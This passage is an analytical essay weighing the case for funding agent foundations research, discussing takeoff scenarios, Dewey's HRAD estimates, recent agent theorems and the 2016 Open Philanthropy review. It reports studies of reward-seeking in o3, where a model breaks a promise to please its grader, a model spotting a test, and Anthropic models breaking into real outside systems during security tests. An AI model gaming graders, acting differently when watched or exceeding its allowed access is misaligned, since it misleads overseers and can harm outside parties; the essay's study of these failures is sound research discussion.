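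Barak thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and that developers have not solved dishonesty or reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. But he expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments, not from one clever idea that the field is missing. He also warns that models already have enough situational awareness that, if they began to scheme, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment.

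The graphs are sketches of one researcher's intuitions. An experiment published four months later gives a specific reason to worry about measures like these. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two models act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

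Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) distinguished reward-seekers from models that care what their developers want by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of one model and trained the first on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that preferred honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that cares what its developers want should break the promise more often when it believes the leadership wants the task finished, while a reward-seeker should break it more often when it believes the grader does.

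They tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had already broken its promise at about the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the striking change is the drop to 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

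Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or leadership as training went on. Its choices between users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little, which suggests that training made it more sensitive to graders rather than to instructions in general. As a check, they trained models to please one known authority, and the method correctly identified it.

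These results have limits. The versions of o3 had no safety training, unlike the models companies release. The tests covered a narrow range of coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between them. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some feature of the documents, other than the beliefs they describe, biased the model towards one side.

Still, the experiment shows how a fix could hide the problem. If developers penalise the broken promise, a reward-seeking model may learn only that graders check promises in such situations. Its score would rise, but its reason for acting would stay the same, and it might behave differently where it thinks nobody is checking. Asking the model to choose between what a grader wants and what a user wants may not reveal the reward-seeking. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised such a choice as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

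Barak's good news is compatible with this, since a competent reward-seeker would also keep improving on alignment tests. But the experiment doesn't show that iteration has failed. Højmark and colleagues found the problem by testing, not by proving a theorem, and developers can now measure it during training and try remedies. An empiricist could reasonably count that as a success for iteration.

Defenders of theory can point to the ideas behind the test. Højmark and colleagues had to define reward-seeking precisely, as the degree to which a model's beliefs about its grader cause its behaviour. For the extreme case, in which a model behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards, they cite conceptual work from 2019, when nobody could have run the experiment. A more complete theory would have to explain when a repair changes a system's aims and when it changes only the system's beliefs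 about who is watching. Without that, developers can keep finding individual tests that a model fails without knowing when to stop looking.

Christiano, a leading advocate of iteration, expects its current tools to become inadequate. According to Patel, he thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

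If repairs fail while progress is slow, theorists could have years to work. If developers see the same fault return after every repair, they have a reason to use that time to look for something deeper. But if they believe their repairs worked, they have no reason to spend it on theory and would probably ignore a theorist who told them otherwise.

### Problems that come in waves

One mathematician who works on AI safety, though not on agent foundations, defends agent foundations by describing alignment problems as a series of waves. The first was to stop chatbots from saying objectionable things. People get to face each later wave only if they solve the one before it, and today's intuitions will probably be of little use after the first few. Physicists' intuitions similarly failed as they studied smaller and smaller things, and they came to rely on abstract mathematics. From the fourth wave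 on, AI systems may behave more like ideal agents, and agent foundations may be one of the few sources of ideas about the problems that arise. The mathematician thinks it would be foolish to reach those waves without any.

The history of physics only partly supports this. Physicists developed quantum mechanics to explain measurements they already had, such as the spectrum of light from hot objects, and probably no one would have found it just by thinking about atoms beforehand. But some of the mathematics already existed. In 1925 Max Born recognised that Werner Heisenberg's strange way of multiplying tables of numbers was matrix multiplication, which mathematicians had studied for decades. This is a better argument for having some mathematicians and concepts available than for expecting a finished theory in advance.

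*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that making steam engines safe between 1700 and 1900 took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work. Developing thermodynamics took 500 to 1,200 of those, or about 4%, and most of the rest went into inspection, materials testing and engineering. These figures are rough, and the author got them from an AI model. The author expects AI safety to be similar, with many layers of precautions and a lot of patching, and is sceptical that one abstract breakthrough will save everybody. But the essay concedes that AI safety may be missing some essential body of theory, because engineers could not have done a good job of making steam engines safe without most of thermodynamics.

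The theory of steam power also came late. Inventors developed safety valves before scientists worked out thermodynamics, and boilers killed people in the meantime. Society could learn this way because people could still build better boilers after one exploded. The waves argument therefore works only if a future wave's first failure would be too severe to learn from, and if that wave is far enough away for theorists to prepare. Yudkowsky has always believed such a failure would come, but now doubts that there is enough time to prepare.

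### A new kind of system

Much of the optimism about trial and error depends on the kind of AI that developers now build. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, for example, says its author has become less worried over the past five years mainly because of the properties of large language models and progress in aligning them. If another design overtook these models, developers would lose some of that reassurance. They would have to learn again how their systems fail, at a time when those systems might already be powerful.

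Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns the way the brain does, expects something like this. In 2025 he argued that language models will not reach full human-level ability, but that a fairly simple, still undiscovered learning method will. He also argued that getting from that method's first promising results to superintelligence may take very little further research. In that future, language models do improve gradually, but their progress is a misleading guide to how the dangerous system will arrive, because that system comes from a different line of research.

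Dwarkesh Patel gives some support to the idea that current models are missing an ingredient. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, and that this makes them less productive at real jobs than their intelligence suggests. But he also expects superintelligence by 2030, and developers might be able to add the missing abilities by extending what they have, without a new architecture.

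The record so far favours people who expect no new paradigm. As Ngo observes, the belief that existing methods would scale has held up well. Developers have greatly changed how they train models, including by using much more reinforcement learning since 2024, but they kept the same broad kind of neural network, and many of their old tests remained useful. Højmark's results suggest that even this kind of change, which is smaller than a new paradigm, can introduce a new fault.

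If Lifland and colleagues' short timelines are right, human researchers have about a year to find a new paradigm before AI takes over their work. The automated researchers might then find one themselves, and much faster, so the change of architecture would arrive as part of the jump. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, human researchers have another fourteen years to discover something better than today's models, which leaves more room for a change that people can see coming.

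To help, a theory would have to describe goals, beliefs and trust in ways that don't depend on how the system works inside. Agent foundations attempts this, which is the strongest reason to prefer it in this scenario to more research on existing models, though its idealised agents may not resemble anything people will build. Researchers would have the time between the new method's first signs of promise and the first dangerous system. That could be many years if the new method also improved gradually, but if Byrnes is right, it would be too short to start anything new.

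### A pause

In the remaining future, people get more time. Kidd told the commenter that takeoff speed mattered less to his decision than how long AI takes to arrive and whether there is a sharp left turn. He thought agent foundations would be most useful in two situations. In the first, AI progress stalls for a long time, so researchers can finish a highly reliable agent design. In the second, governments forbid superintelligence while weaker AIs work on how to align it, and human experts can use existing theory to judge the AIs' answers. The commenter agreed that checking AI's work was the best argument for the field.

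Paul Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms immediately, and to resume only when they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the proposal as a pause until both security and alignment are ready, and reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

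Barak thinks society's lack of preparation is perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he doesn't think a pause is feasible, and he isn't confident that governments would use the time wisely.

A pause would also have to be long for theory to benefit much. A pause to secure a company's models might last only months. MIRI published its research agenda in 2014 and let its agent foundations team go in 2024 with no usable design, so six more months would have added only 5% to the time available. A pause that continued until alignment was ready could last for years, which would help theory much more. Theory would also have a clear use, because governments would need to decide what developers must show before restarting. A good test record might be enough, but governments would need other evidence if the world had paused because it no longer trusted such records.

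A short pause would be most useful to people who had already begun working on the theory. This is a reason to fund the work before the pause, even though a funder might reasonably consider waiting for it.

### When progress is slow and repairs fail

The commenter's dilemma is convincing about the extremes, but the commenter treats slow progress as nearly the same as successful iteration. This leaves out futures in which developers have years to fix their systems but work on the wrong problem.

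Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 70% chance that takeoff is slow, and that repairs fail in one slow future in five. Suppose theorists have a 10% chance of producing something usable in time if takeoff is slow and repairs fail. If takeoff is fast, the theory is always needed but has only a 1% chance of being ready. The chance that theory is both needed and ready is then

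slow takeoff: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.014

fast takeoff: 0.3 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.003

More than four-fifths of the total comes from the case the dilemma omits, in which takeoff is slow but repairs still fail. If repairs fail in only one slow future in fifty, the contribution from slow takeoff falls to 0.0014, and the total falls by about three-quarters. The argument for the hedge therefore depends more on how often slow progress leaves a serious problem unsolved than on the speed of takeoff.

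One in fifty looks too low after the o3 results. An ordinary training run for capability, with nobody trying to produce the fault, made a model more sensitive to what its grader would reward, and the model followed its developers' wishes less closely. One in five may be too high, because researchers did find the fault and nobody has shown that it survives all further training. The evidence from Anthropic makes a slow takeoff less likely and shortens the slow futures that remain, so a 10% chance of finishing the theory begins to look too high.

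Even if AI progress is slow, developers may keep using familiar methods because those methods appear to work. The theory is most valuable when repairs fail visibly. If the failures go unnoticed, it helps only if it first shows people that something is wrong.

Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case things take longer. By that standard, agent foundations would be a poor main plan but could be part of the fallback.

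| Future | Time left to use the theory | What the theory must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Late jump in capability | Weeks or months, so the theory must already exist | Reasons to trust a system before anyone has tested it |
| Repairs fail and developers notice | Possibly years | A way to tell a changed goal from a better disguise |
| Repairs fail and nobody notices | Possibly years, but no demand | A warning that developers can check and will believe |
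| New architecture | Anything from months to many years | Concepts that carry over between designs |
| Pause or long stall | As long as it lasts | A standard for when it is safe to go on |

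## Would the theory apply to the AI systems that are actually built?

A theory of agents is useless, even to people who badly need one, if it doesn't fit their AI systems. How close the fit must be depends on how they want to use it. Engineers use aerodynamics for calculations when they design a wing. Hospital staff use the germ theory of disease more loosely, to decide what to wash and what to worry about. Defenders of agent foundations have hoped for both kinds of use.

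### Four uses, and how precise a theory each needs

Rice and Manheim group the arguments for highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the core of MIRI's agenda, by how the theory would help with AI safety.

The most modest argument, called incidental utility, is only that the research teaches people something relevant to safety. The researcher Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory helps people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures. This argument doesn't need a precise theory and is easy to defend, but it doesn't help a funder choose between HRAD and anything else that teaches people something. Dai stopped working on decision theory partly because he worried that it would speed up AI.

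The bolder claim in the other three arguments is that nobody can align very capable AI without this research. In the deconfusion argument, clearer concepts would help developers notice, explain and avoid problems, even if researchers never arrive at a final theory. The precise specification argument requires a theory exact enough for engineers to build an agent from it and know how the agent reasons, so the theory must cover at least one powerful AI system. The prediction argument requires a theory that covers all powerful AI systems, because people must be able to use it to work out roughly what *any* agent will do, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

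Rice and Manheim call a theory "precise" if it remains reliable at least two steps away from what it directly describes, and imprecise if it is reliable for one step at most. HRAD starts two steps away, because researchers would have to use a theory of ideal reasoning to learn about machine learning, and then use what they learned to understand a future superhuman system. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher and critic of HRAD, accepts that clear thinking can help at one step. For instance, it has helped people see why they may be unable to just unplug a dangerous AI. But he doubts that MIRI's theories will ever be precise enough for two steps.

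A reader of an early version of this argument objected that every theory loses accuracy at each step, and that a good theory lets people calculate how much. Economists can still use the assumption that buyers are perfectly rational, though they know it's false, because they can begin to estimate how wrong it is. Whether people can estimate a theory's error seems a better standard for safety work, where an error of unknown size is often worse than a large one that people can allow for.

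Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, rules out prediction in the literal sense, because it shows that no procedure can correctly answer any non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. The researcher John Wentworth aims at a weaker kind of prediction. The laws of quantum mechanics determine how a gas behaves, but in practice physicists need statistical mechanics to predict its pressure. A network's weights similarly determine what it does, and Wentworth wants an equivalent of statistical mechanics to predict what agents will do.

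Theory could also help in ways that fall between designing an AI from theorems and merely being less confused. One alignment theorist would ideally like a practical algorithm with a proof that it is aligned. Failing that, researchers could prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and design a practical one by analogy. Q-learning is a precedent from machine learning. This simple method of learning from rewards provably finds the best behaviour under certain conditions, and its neural-network version worked well despite having no such proof when researchers adopted it. The theorist's last resort is a rigorous model of each way an AI could fail, with informal arguments that a particular system avoids all of these failures.

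### Does intelligence have compact laws?

Precise specification and prediction both assume that there is a precise theory to find. Richard Ngo, who was sceptical of this belief at the time, named it "realism about rationality" in 2018. He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, for planets and tennis balls alike. Fitness is also real and important, but it depends on so many details of an organism and its surroundings that no short formula gives its value. People who disagree about HRAD often disagree about whether intelligence is more like momentum or fitness.

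Paul Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be messy. Defenders reply that motion must have looked messy before Newton, as life did before Darwin and mathematical thought before Turing. A subject nobody understands looks much like one with no simple laws. They add that very few people have looked for a compact theory of intelligence, while enormous effort has gone into deep learning.

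The weakness of this reply is that its examples are all successes. People have also looked for compact laws of history and of the human mind, with much less success. Even when people find a compact law, they may not be able to use it to learn what they want to know. For example, natural selection is a very simple theory, but nobody could use it to work out what a whale looks like.

The success of deep learning is weaker evidence against realism than it may seem. Developers didn't need laws of intelligence to get this far, but such laws may still exist. Engineers built working steam engines before anyone had worked out the laws of thermodynamics.

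Not everyone who works on agent foundations is a realist. Abram Demski wrote in 2018 that he doesn't think there is a true rationality or a true decision theory out in the world. He does the work because he is still confused about agency and thinks AI safety is fairly hopeless while people remain so confused. If he is right, a sceptic about compact laws could still support the research to get clearer concepts, but should not expect engineers to build anything directly from it.

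### From 25% to 10%

Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) is the most careful attempt to put numbers on this. Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had given money to MIRI. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for highly reliable agent design (HRAD). He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and standard decision theory were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had some description of what it was doing that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that HRAD would provide that description.

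He put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, and two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that it inspired their work, but he thought this was much less than MIRI was promising. He reasoned that if HRAD suited advanced AI, and advanced AI resembled the systems of 2017, some early results should already have been useful. He also thought that developers might be able to use the theory only through approximations, which might lose the properties that made it attractive, though he had no evidence for this. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would be very different from the systems of 2017.

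Dewey was also discouraged that few AI researchers strongly supported HRAD, including among the outside experts who had reviewed some of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Given both concerns, he estimated a 20% chance that a mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI by the time anyone could build advanced AI, if researchers did relatively little other work on alignment.

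But researchers would also do other work, and he was about 75% confident that some of it was more promising. He was thinking mainly of an approach based on Christiano's ideas, in which people train an AI to *reason* in ways they demonstrate or approve. Such an AI could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It also would not need to understand human values perfectly, since even a vague understanding is enough to see that people don't want to be killed or manipulated. If this worked, HRAD would have little left to add, so he lowered his 20% estimate to about 10%.

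If HRAD were useful only when the other research failed, and its prospects were the same in that case as in any other, Dewey's estimate would be 20% × 25% = 5%. His higher figure suggests that he expected HRAD to help more often when other approaches failed, or to help somewhat even when they succeeded. He wrote that serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD, and a funder looking for a hedge wants research that becomes more promising when the main approach struggles. He also respected MIRI's researchers and thought it would be a mistake to give their view only a 1% chance of being nearer the truth than his.

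Dewey's 10% is the chance that HRAD would help if it reached a high level of maturity. The chance that funding it leads to a mature theory that helps is lower, because researchers may never get that far. If the theory has a one in five chance of maturing in time, 10% becomes 2%. The pilot programme described earlier, which cost 2 and could lead to a gain of 80, broke even at 2.5%, so with Dewey's figure it would be worth funding only if the theory had at least a one in four chance of maturing. But an unfinished theory might still clear up some confusion, and that benefit isn't included in the 10%. Dewey still wanted somebody to fund at least some HRAD work.

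### Small mistakes made early

Nate Soares of MIRI commented that Dewey's analysis was a decent summary of why MIRI prioritised HRAD, but he corrected the premise that even minor mistakes in an AI's design are likely to cause a catastrophe. He claimed instead that many mistakes that look small early in the design process later make the system extremely hard to align.

He compared them to a decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the beginning. A program that copies text therefore keeps going until it reaches a zero. If the text is longer than the space set aside for it, the program can overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and attackers have exploited this for decades.

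The example shows how a minor early choice can become very hard to undo, but it doesn't show that theory would have prevented the mistake. The designers of C knew the alternative, because C's ancestor BCPL stored a string's length at the start, but they thought a marker at the end was more convenient. AI developers could likewise fully understand a danger and still choose the design that is easier to work with.

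Soares did not expect advanced AI to need bug-free or provably safe code. He thought a seriously flawed design would most likely fail to work. Otherwise, its developers might easily see that it was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. The second case is close to the future in which theory has its best chance of being useful, where progress is gradual and repairs visibly fail.

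He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory helps. It had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as favouring simple hypotheses and searching through possible moves. His preferred precedents were Bayes, Turing and Shannon, whose work helps researchers recognise which tools suit a problem and whether they are making progress. He hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty would help in the way Bayesian justifications already help machine learning. This reasonably answers the complaint that nobody builds systems from axioms, but leaves open whether HRAD will produce anything as useful as Bayes's theorem.

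When Dewey asked which failures HRAD would address, Soares gave examples that included a goal that matches the intended one in a weak system but diverges from it in a stronger one, and a system with reasons to mislead its programmers. Both look more plausible now that Højmark and colleagues have found late versions of o3 acting to satisfy the grader instead of the developers. But those researchers found the problem with experiments, and Soares expected HRAD to help with such failures only by improving people's general understanding of AI.

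### How the premises have aged

Dewey's premise that advanced AI would probably resemble existing machine learning has held up well, as has Christiano's similar expectation. By Dewey's own reasoning, this should lower the 25% estimate, since so much of it depended on AI turning out differently.

Dewey's optimism about learning from humans has held up less well. Human feedback became a standard part of training and helped turn language models into usable assistants, but Dewey was counting on people to approve how an AI *reasons*. Developers now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning that rewards results, and a chain of reasoning can earn that reward without a person endorsing each step. The o3 experiments suggest that such training can make a model focus more on its grader. Dewey's argument therefore doesn't cover an important part of current AI training.

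He also hoped that AI systems would recognise unfamiliar situations, become more cautious and check with people. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The developers had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. This behaviour was close to the opposite of what he hoped for, although the tests were unusual.

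He was right that some informative failures would appear before AI became extremely powerful. He also expected researchers who cared about alignment to notice if those failures showed a need for HRAD. So far they have mostly responded with better tests and training. This is some evidence that the theory is unnecessary, but the evidence would be stronger if more people who know the theory were looking at these failures.

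The first change makes HRAD less likely to apply, but the problems with learning from humans make an alternative to that approach more valuable. The 10% figure is no longer a current estimate.

### A safe design that nobody wants to use

Even a successful design could go unused. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra resources needed to make an AI safe, compared with making an unsafe AI that does the same job. A company might agree to train a model for 1% longer, but it is much less likely to accept a design that needs 100 times the computing power and three more years of testing.

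Gradual progress makes it harder for precisely specified systems to compete. If one developer were far ahead, it might be able to afford an expensive design and still finish first. In a gradual transition, several developers would probably have similar systems, and customers would already rely on the cheaper kind. A developer that started again from theorems would lose to competitors that didn't. Governments could require the expensive design, but they would have to enforce the requirement wherever people build advanced AI.

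The objection assumes that agent foundations can only produce a new and expensive kind of AI. Theorists can reject that assumption, and they also want the alignment tax to be as low as possible. AI progress could also be gradual while the methods keep changing, which would give developers more chances to adopt a new design.

Ngo has a more direct reply, since he wants to apply the theory to neural networks that developers would have built anyway. In *What just happened?* he suggests that people overlooked this option because they treated "build the AI" and "align the AI" as consecutive steps. In practice, developers apply alignment techniques throughout training. Ngo thinks the phrase "prosaic AI alignment" added to the confusion. Christiano seems to have meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but many people thought the alignment methods had to be prosaic too.

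This largely answers the tax objection. Developers might give up very little by using a theory to decide which training to avoid or what to look for inside a network. But the theory would have to describe systems that other people designed for other purposes, which is harder than describing one system built to match it. Ngo avoids the tax objection by asking for something closer to prediction. A theory that covered only large trained networks would be enough for his purposes, but he gives no example of a technique from agent foundations that has worked on such a network.

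### Training a network on random computation

If theory can help with neural networks, we should be able to find some early connections between the two. One involves Solomonoff induction, the ideal but uncomputable prediction method that AIXI uses. This method gives most weight to the shortest programs that fit the data.

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) tried a rough approximation. He passed random characters through small neural networks with random weights, and often passed the results through more of them. The resulting strings were partly predictable and unrelated to human language. He then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on about 20 million of these strings.

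He tested how well the transformer, which hadn't been trained on any real text, predicted the next character in Wikipedia articles, a German book and computer code. Blind guessing among 256 possible characters has a loss of 8 bits per character, and the transformer did better on everything he tried. On the real-world data it also clearly beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from the few before it, and larger transformers did better still. But it didn't beat the simple model on most of the artificial tests, and it couldn't solve some easy puzzles, such as predicting six random bits repeated in reverse order.

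Bloem then trained networks on real text or code. A network pre-trained on random strings reached roughly the same level as a fresh one about a million examples sooner, not counting the 20 million artificial examples used in pre-training. He thinks the small remaining difference in final performance might disappear with better tuning, although the pre-trained network kept more of its ability on other kinds of data.

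One agent foundations researcher sees this as evidence that language models approximate Solomonoff induction when they learn from the text in their prompts. He had predicted that they would be fairly good at guessing the output of random programs without special training, and reports that they are. He admits the connection is very loose. If it became tighter, theorems about Solomonoff induction might help explain language models.

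So far the result bears very little on safety. Bloem measured prediction, not goals or behaviour, and he warns that his method could remove a limit on AI's growth by reducing the need for real data. The result weakens Dewey's complaint that Solomonoff induction had no practical use, but Dewey was asking whether anyone had used such a theory to find or fix a fault, and Bloem didn't do that.

### What a capable agent must know

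*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a certain range of tasks must have an accurate model of its environment contained in its behaviour, however its developers trained it. An outsider can extract this model by watching what the agent does when given different goals.

Suppose a machine has a lever that sometimes releases a ball. An observer tells the agent to pull the lever 100 times and lets it choose between two goals: getting at most 30 balls, or getting more than 30. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. If the observer repeats this with other thresholds and the agent switches at about 40, the observer can infer that the chance of a ball is about 40%, without asking the agent what it believes or looking inside it.

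The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from every other. The agent sees the whole state and can pursue sequences of up to *n* sub-goals. Its chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If an action leads to some outcome with probability *P*, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

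For an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals but succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the estimate of a 50% chance is off by at most 10 percentage points. With 10,001 sub-goals, the error is at most one point. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not have such a model.

An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The models extracted from them were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

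*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. This matters because real AI systems rarely see everything and often act partly at random. The paper also shows, using goals that offer only two alternatives, that less general agents contain enough information to recover a model.

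Richens and colleagues think developers could use extracted models to check the plans of an AI that knows more than they do. That would be useful, but an extracted model could entirely miss rare disasters, which a safety check most needs to catch. Under the formula, with 101 sub-goals and the same half-as-good agent, the error in the model's estimate of a 0.1% chance can be more than six times the chance itself.

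The larger gap is that the theorem covers what an agent knows but not what it wants. It assumes the agent pursues whatever goal people give it, and getting an agent to do that is much of the alignment problem. Still, the theorem is a good example of the kind of theory Ngo needs, because it applies to systems that nobody designed with the theory in mind.

### When an approximation starts to act

In the comments on Dewey's analysis, Christiano pointed out that Solomonoff induction and logical induction have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning, and suggested that these problems might connect MIRI's work with the mainstream. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies a problem of this kind, and so addresses Dewey's worry that approximations would lose the theory's good properties.

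A predictor that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in situations that were rare in training. This may not matter much if it is only used to make predictions. But an agent that uses it to plan will look for the actions with the best predicted results, and those may be actions whose results the predictor overestimates.

Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each between two options. One sequence of choices gives it a 25% chance of a reward, and every other sequence gives it 50%. Its predictor is right about every sequence except that one, for which it predicts 75%. That sequence comes up about once in a million attempts during random training, so the average error is almost zero. But the agent will choose it every time, because it has the highest predicted chance of a reward.

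Suwandi proved that the effects of rare environments and rare actions can multiply. If training includes an environment one time in 1,000 and the relevant actions one time in 100, the bound on the agent's error in that environment can grow by a factor of 100,000. This can happen when the agent can tell which environment it is in before it makes the faulty predictions, even if it found out only after taking the rare actions. The environment's rarity doesn't matter if all the environments look the same before every prediction that counts towards the error. He also showed that the error does multiply this way, up to a constant, in infinitely many computable environments.

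He applied this to Golden Handcuffs, a 2026 proposal for an ideal agent that hands control to a human mentor when its prospects look bad enough. An agent with an approximate predictor could miss some of these moments. If its developers know how large the predictor's errors can be, they can compensate by making the agent hand over control earlier. But Suwandi gives an example in which the two agents always agree about whether to ask for help, yet in one possible world the ideal agent never fails and the approximate one always does.

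Of the recent results, this one is the most relevant to safety. It gives a precise reason not to trust a good average score from training, and it implies that testers should look hardest at unusual situations that the agent has reasons to seek out. It also specifies what an approximation would have to achieve before people could rely on an ideal agent's guarantees. But Suwandi says that none of his results explains the behaviour of a trained network, and showing that any real network meets his conditions is a separate problem. Machine learning researchers already knew that planners exploit errors in their models, so the theory describes a known danger more exactly.

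### A contributor who sees little connection

Some agent foundations researchers don't claim that their work will help with present AI. In 2026, one early contributor wrote that he doesn't think the field has much connection to aligning the AIs that people are developing now. He had supplied the main result of a well-known paper on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. He calls agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. He says he is somewhat allergic to overselling, and he leaves it to others to decide whether the field deserves funding.

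His opinion deserves weight because he knows the field well and has no obvious reason to play it down. It isn't decisive, since he was talking about current AI, and a hedge is supposed to help when the future turns out differently. But this defense of the field gets weaker the longer AI continues to consist of large neural networks.

The recent theorems make him look slightly too pessimistic, at least if agent foundations includes work from outside MIRI's tradition. They show that researchers can prove things about capable agents without knowing how those agents work inside, but none yet lets a developer tell whether a particular network has the goals its makers intended. A funder who hopes for an AI designed from theory should now put the chance that the theory applies well below Dewey's 25%. An estimate near 25% could still be reasonable if she hopes for better tests and clearer warnings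 about neural networks, though that is more modest help than MIRI set out to provide.

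## How can a funder tell whether theory is making progress?

In the earlier example, a funder paid 2 for a pilot and learned for certain whether a theory was useful before she spent 20 on the full programme. No real pilot is that reliable. Suppose a pilot looks good 60% of the time when the theory is useful and 20% of the time when it isn't. The chance that the theory is useful is still 10%, so she will see a useful theory look good in 6% of cases and a useless one look good in 18%. Scaling up a useful theory gains her 80 and scaling up a useless one loses her 20, so the pilot is now worth

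−2 + 0.06 × 80 − 0.18 × 20 = −0.8

It was worth +6 when she could trust the result.

A good result is still informative because it is three times as likely if the theory is useful as if it is useless. It raises the chance of usefulness from 10% to 25%, above the 20% at which the full programme breaks even. But acting on the result gains her only 1.2 on average, and the pilot cost her 2. If useless theories looked good only 10% of the time, the pilot would gain her 1 after its cost. If they looked good 30% of the time, a good result would raise the chance to just 18%, which is below break-even, so she would have no reason to act on it.

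A funder who supports theory in order to learn from it needs a test that useless theories usually fail. Mathematicians can prove any number of theorems that have no bearing on AI safety, so proofs alone aren't enough to show progress.

### The 2016 review

When Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI in 2016, it tried hard to find out whether MIRI's theory was good. MIRI was spending a little under $2 million a year, and a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let it hire four to six more researchers.

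MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months for review, four about logical uncertainty and one about systems that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the four that MIRI had written up. Eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors, also wrote reviews. MIRI hadn't written up the fifth, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed it. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make advanced AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

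Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could fund. Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarised its advisors' view by comparing MIRI's total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

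This comparison covers only part of what MIRI had produced. Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what MIRI's next hire might add. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have helped write.

The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, AI seems to be on that path, so by their standard the research looks less useful than it did then.

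### A hard problem that may never arise

The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on Vingean reflection, the problem of how a program can decide whether to trust a new version of itself. Their tool gets around the obstacle from Gödel's theorem for any chosen number of generations, but each extra generation requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets.

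In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of this paper guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer noted that nobody had yet used the tool on an actual self-updating program. One of the funder's advisors thought the paper looked like MIRI's most impressive work, but still rated it less promising than most safety research. That advisor expected future AI to rely mainly on rules of thumb instead of proofs, and therefore thought the problem the paper solved would probably never come up.

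MIRI had expected a poor reception. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes the predictions Soares sent the funder beforehand, which gave the four papers chances of 8%, 10%, 20% and 25% of a good outside review. One paper was a clear success, which is roughly consistent with those predictions, but he had given that paper only a 10% chance.

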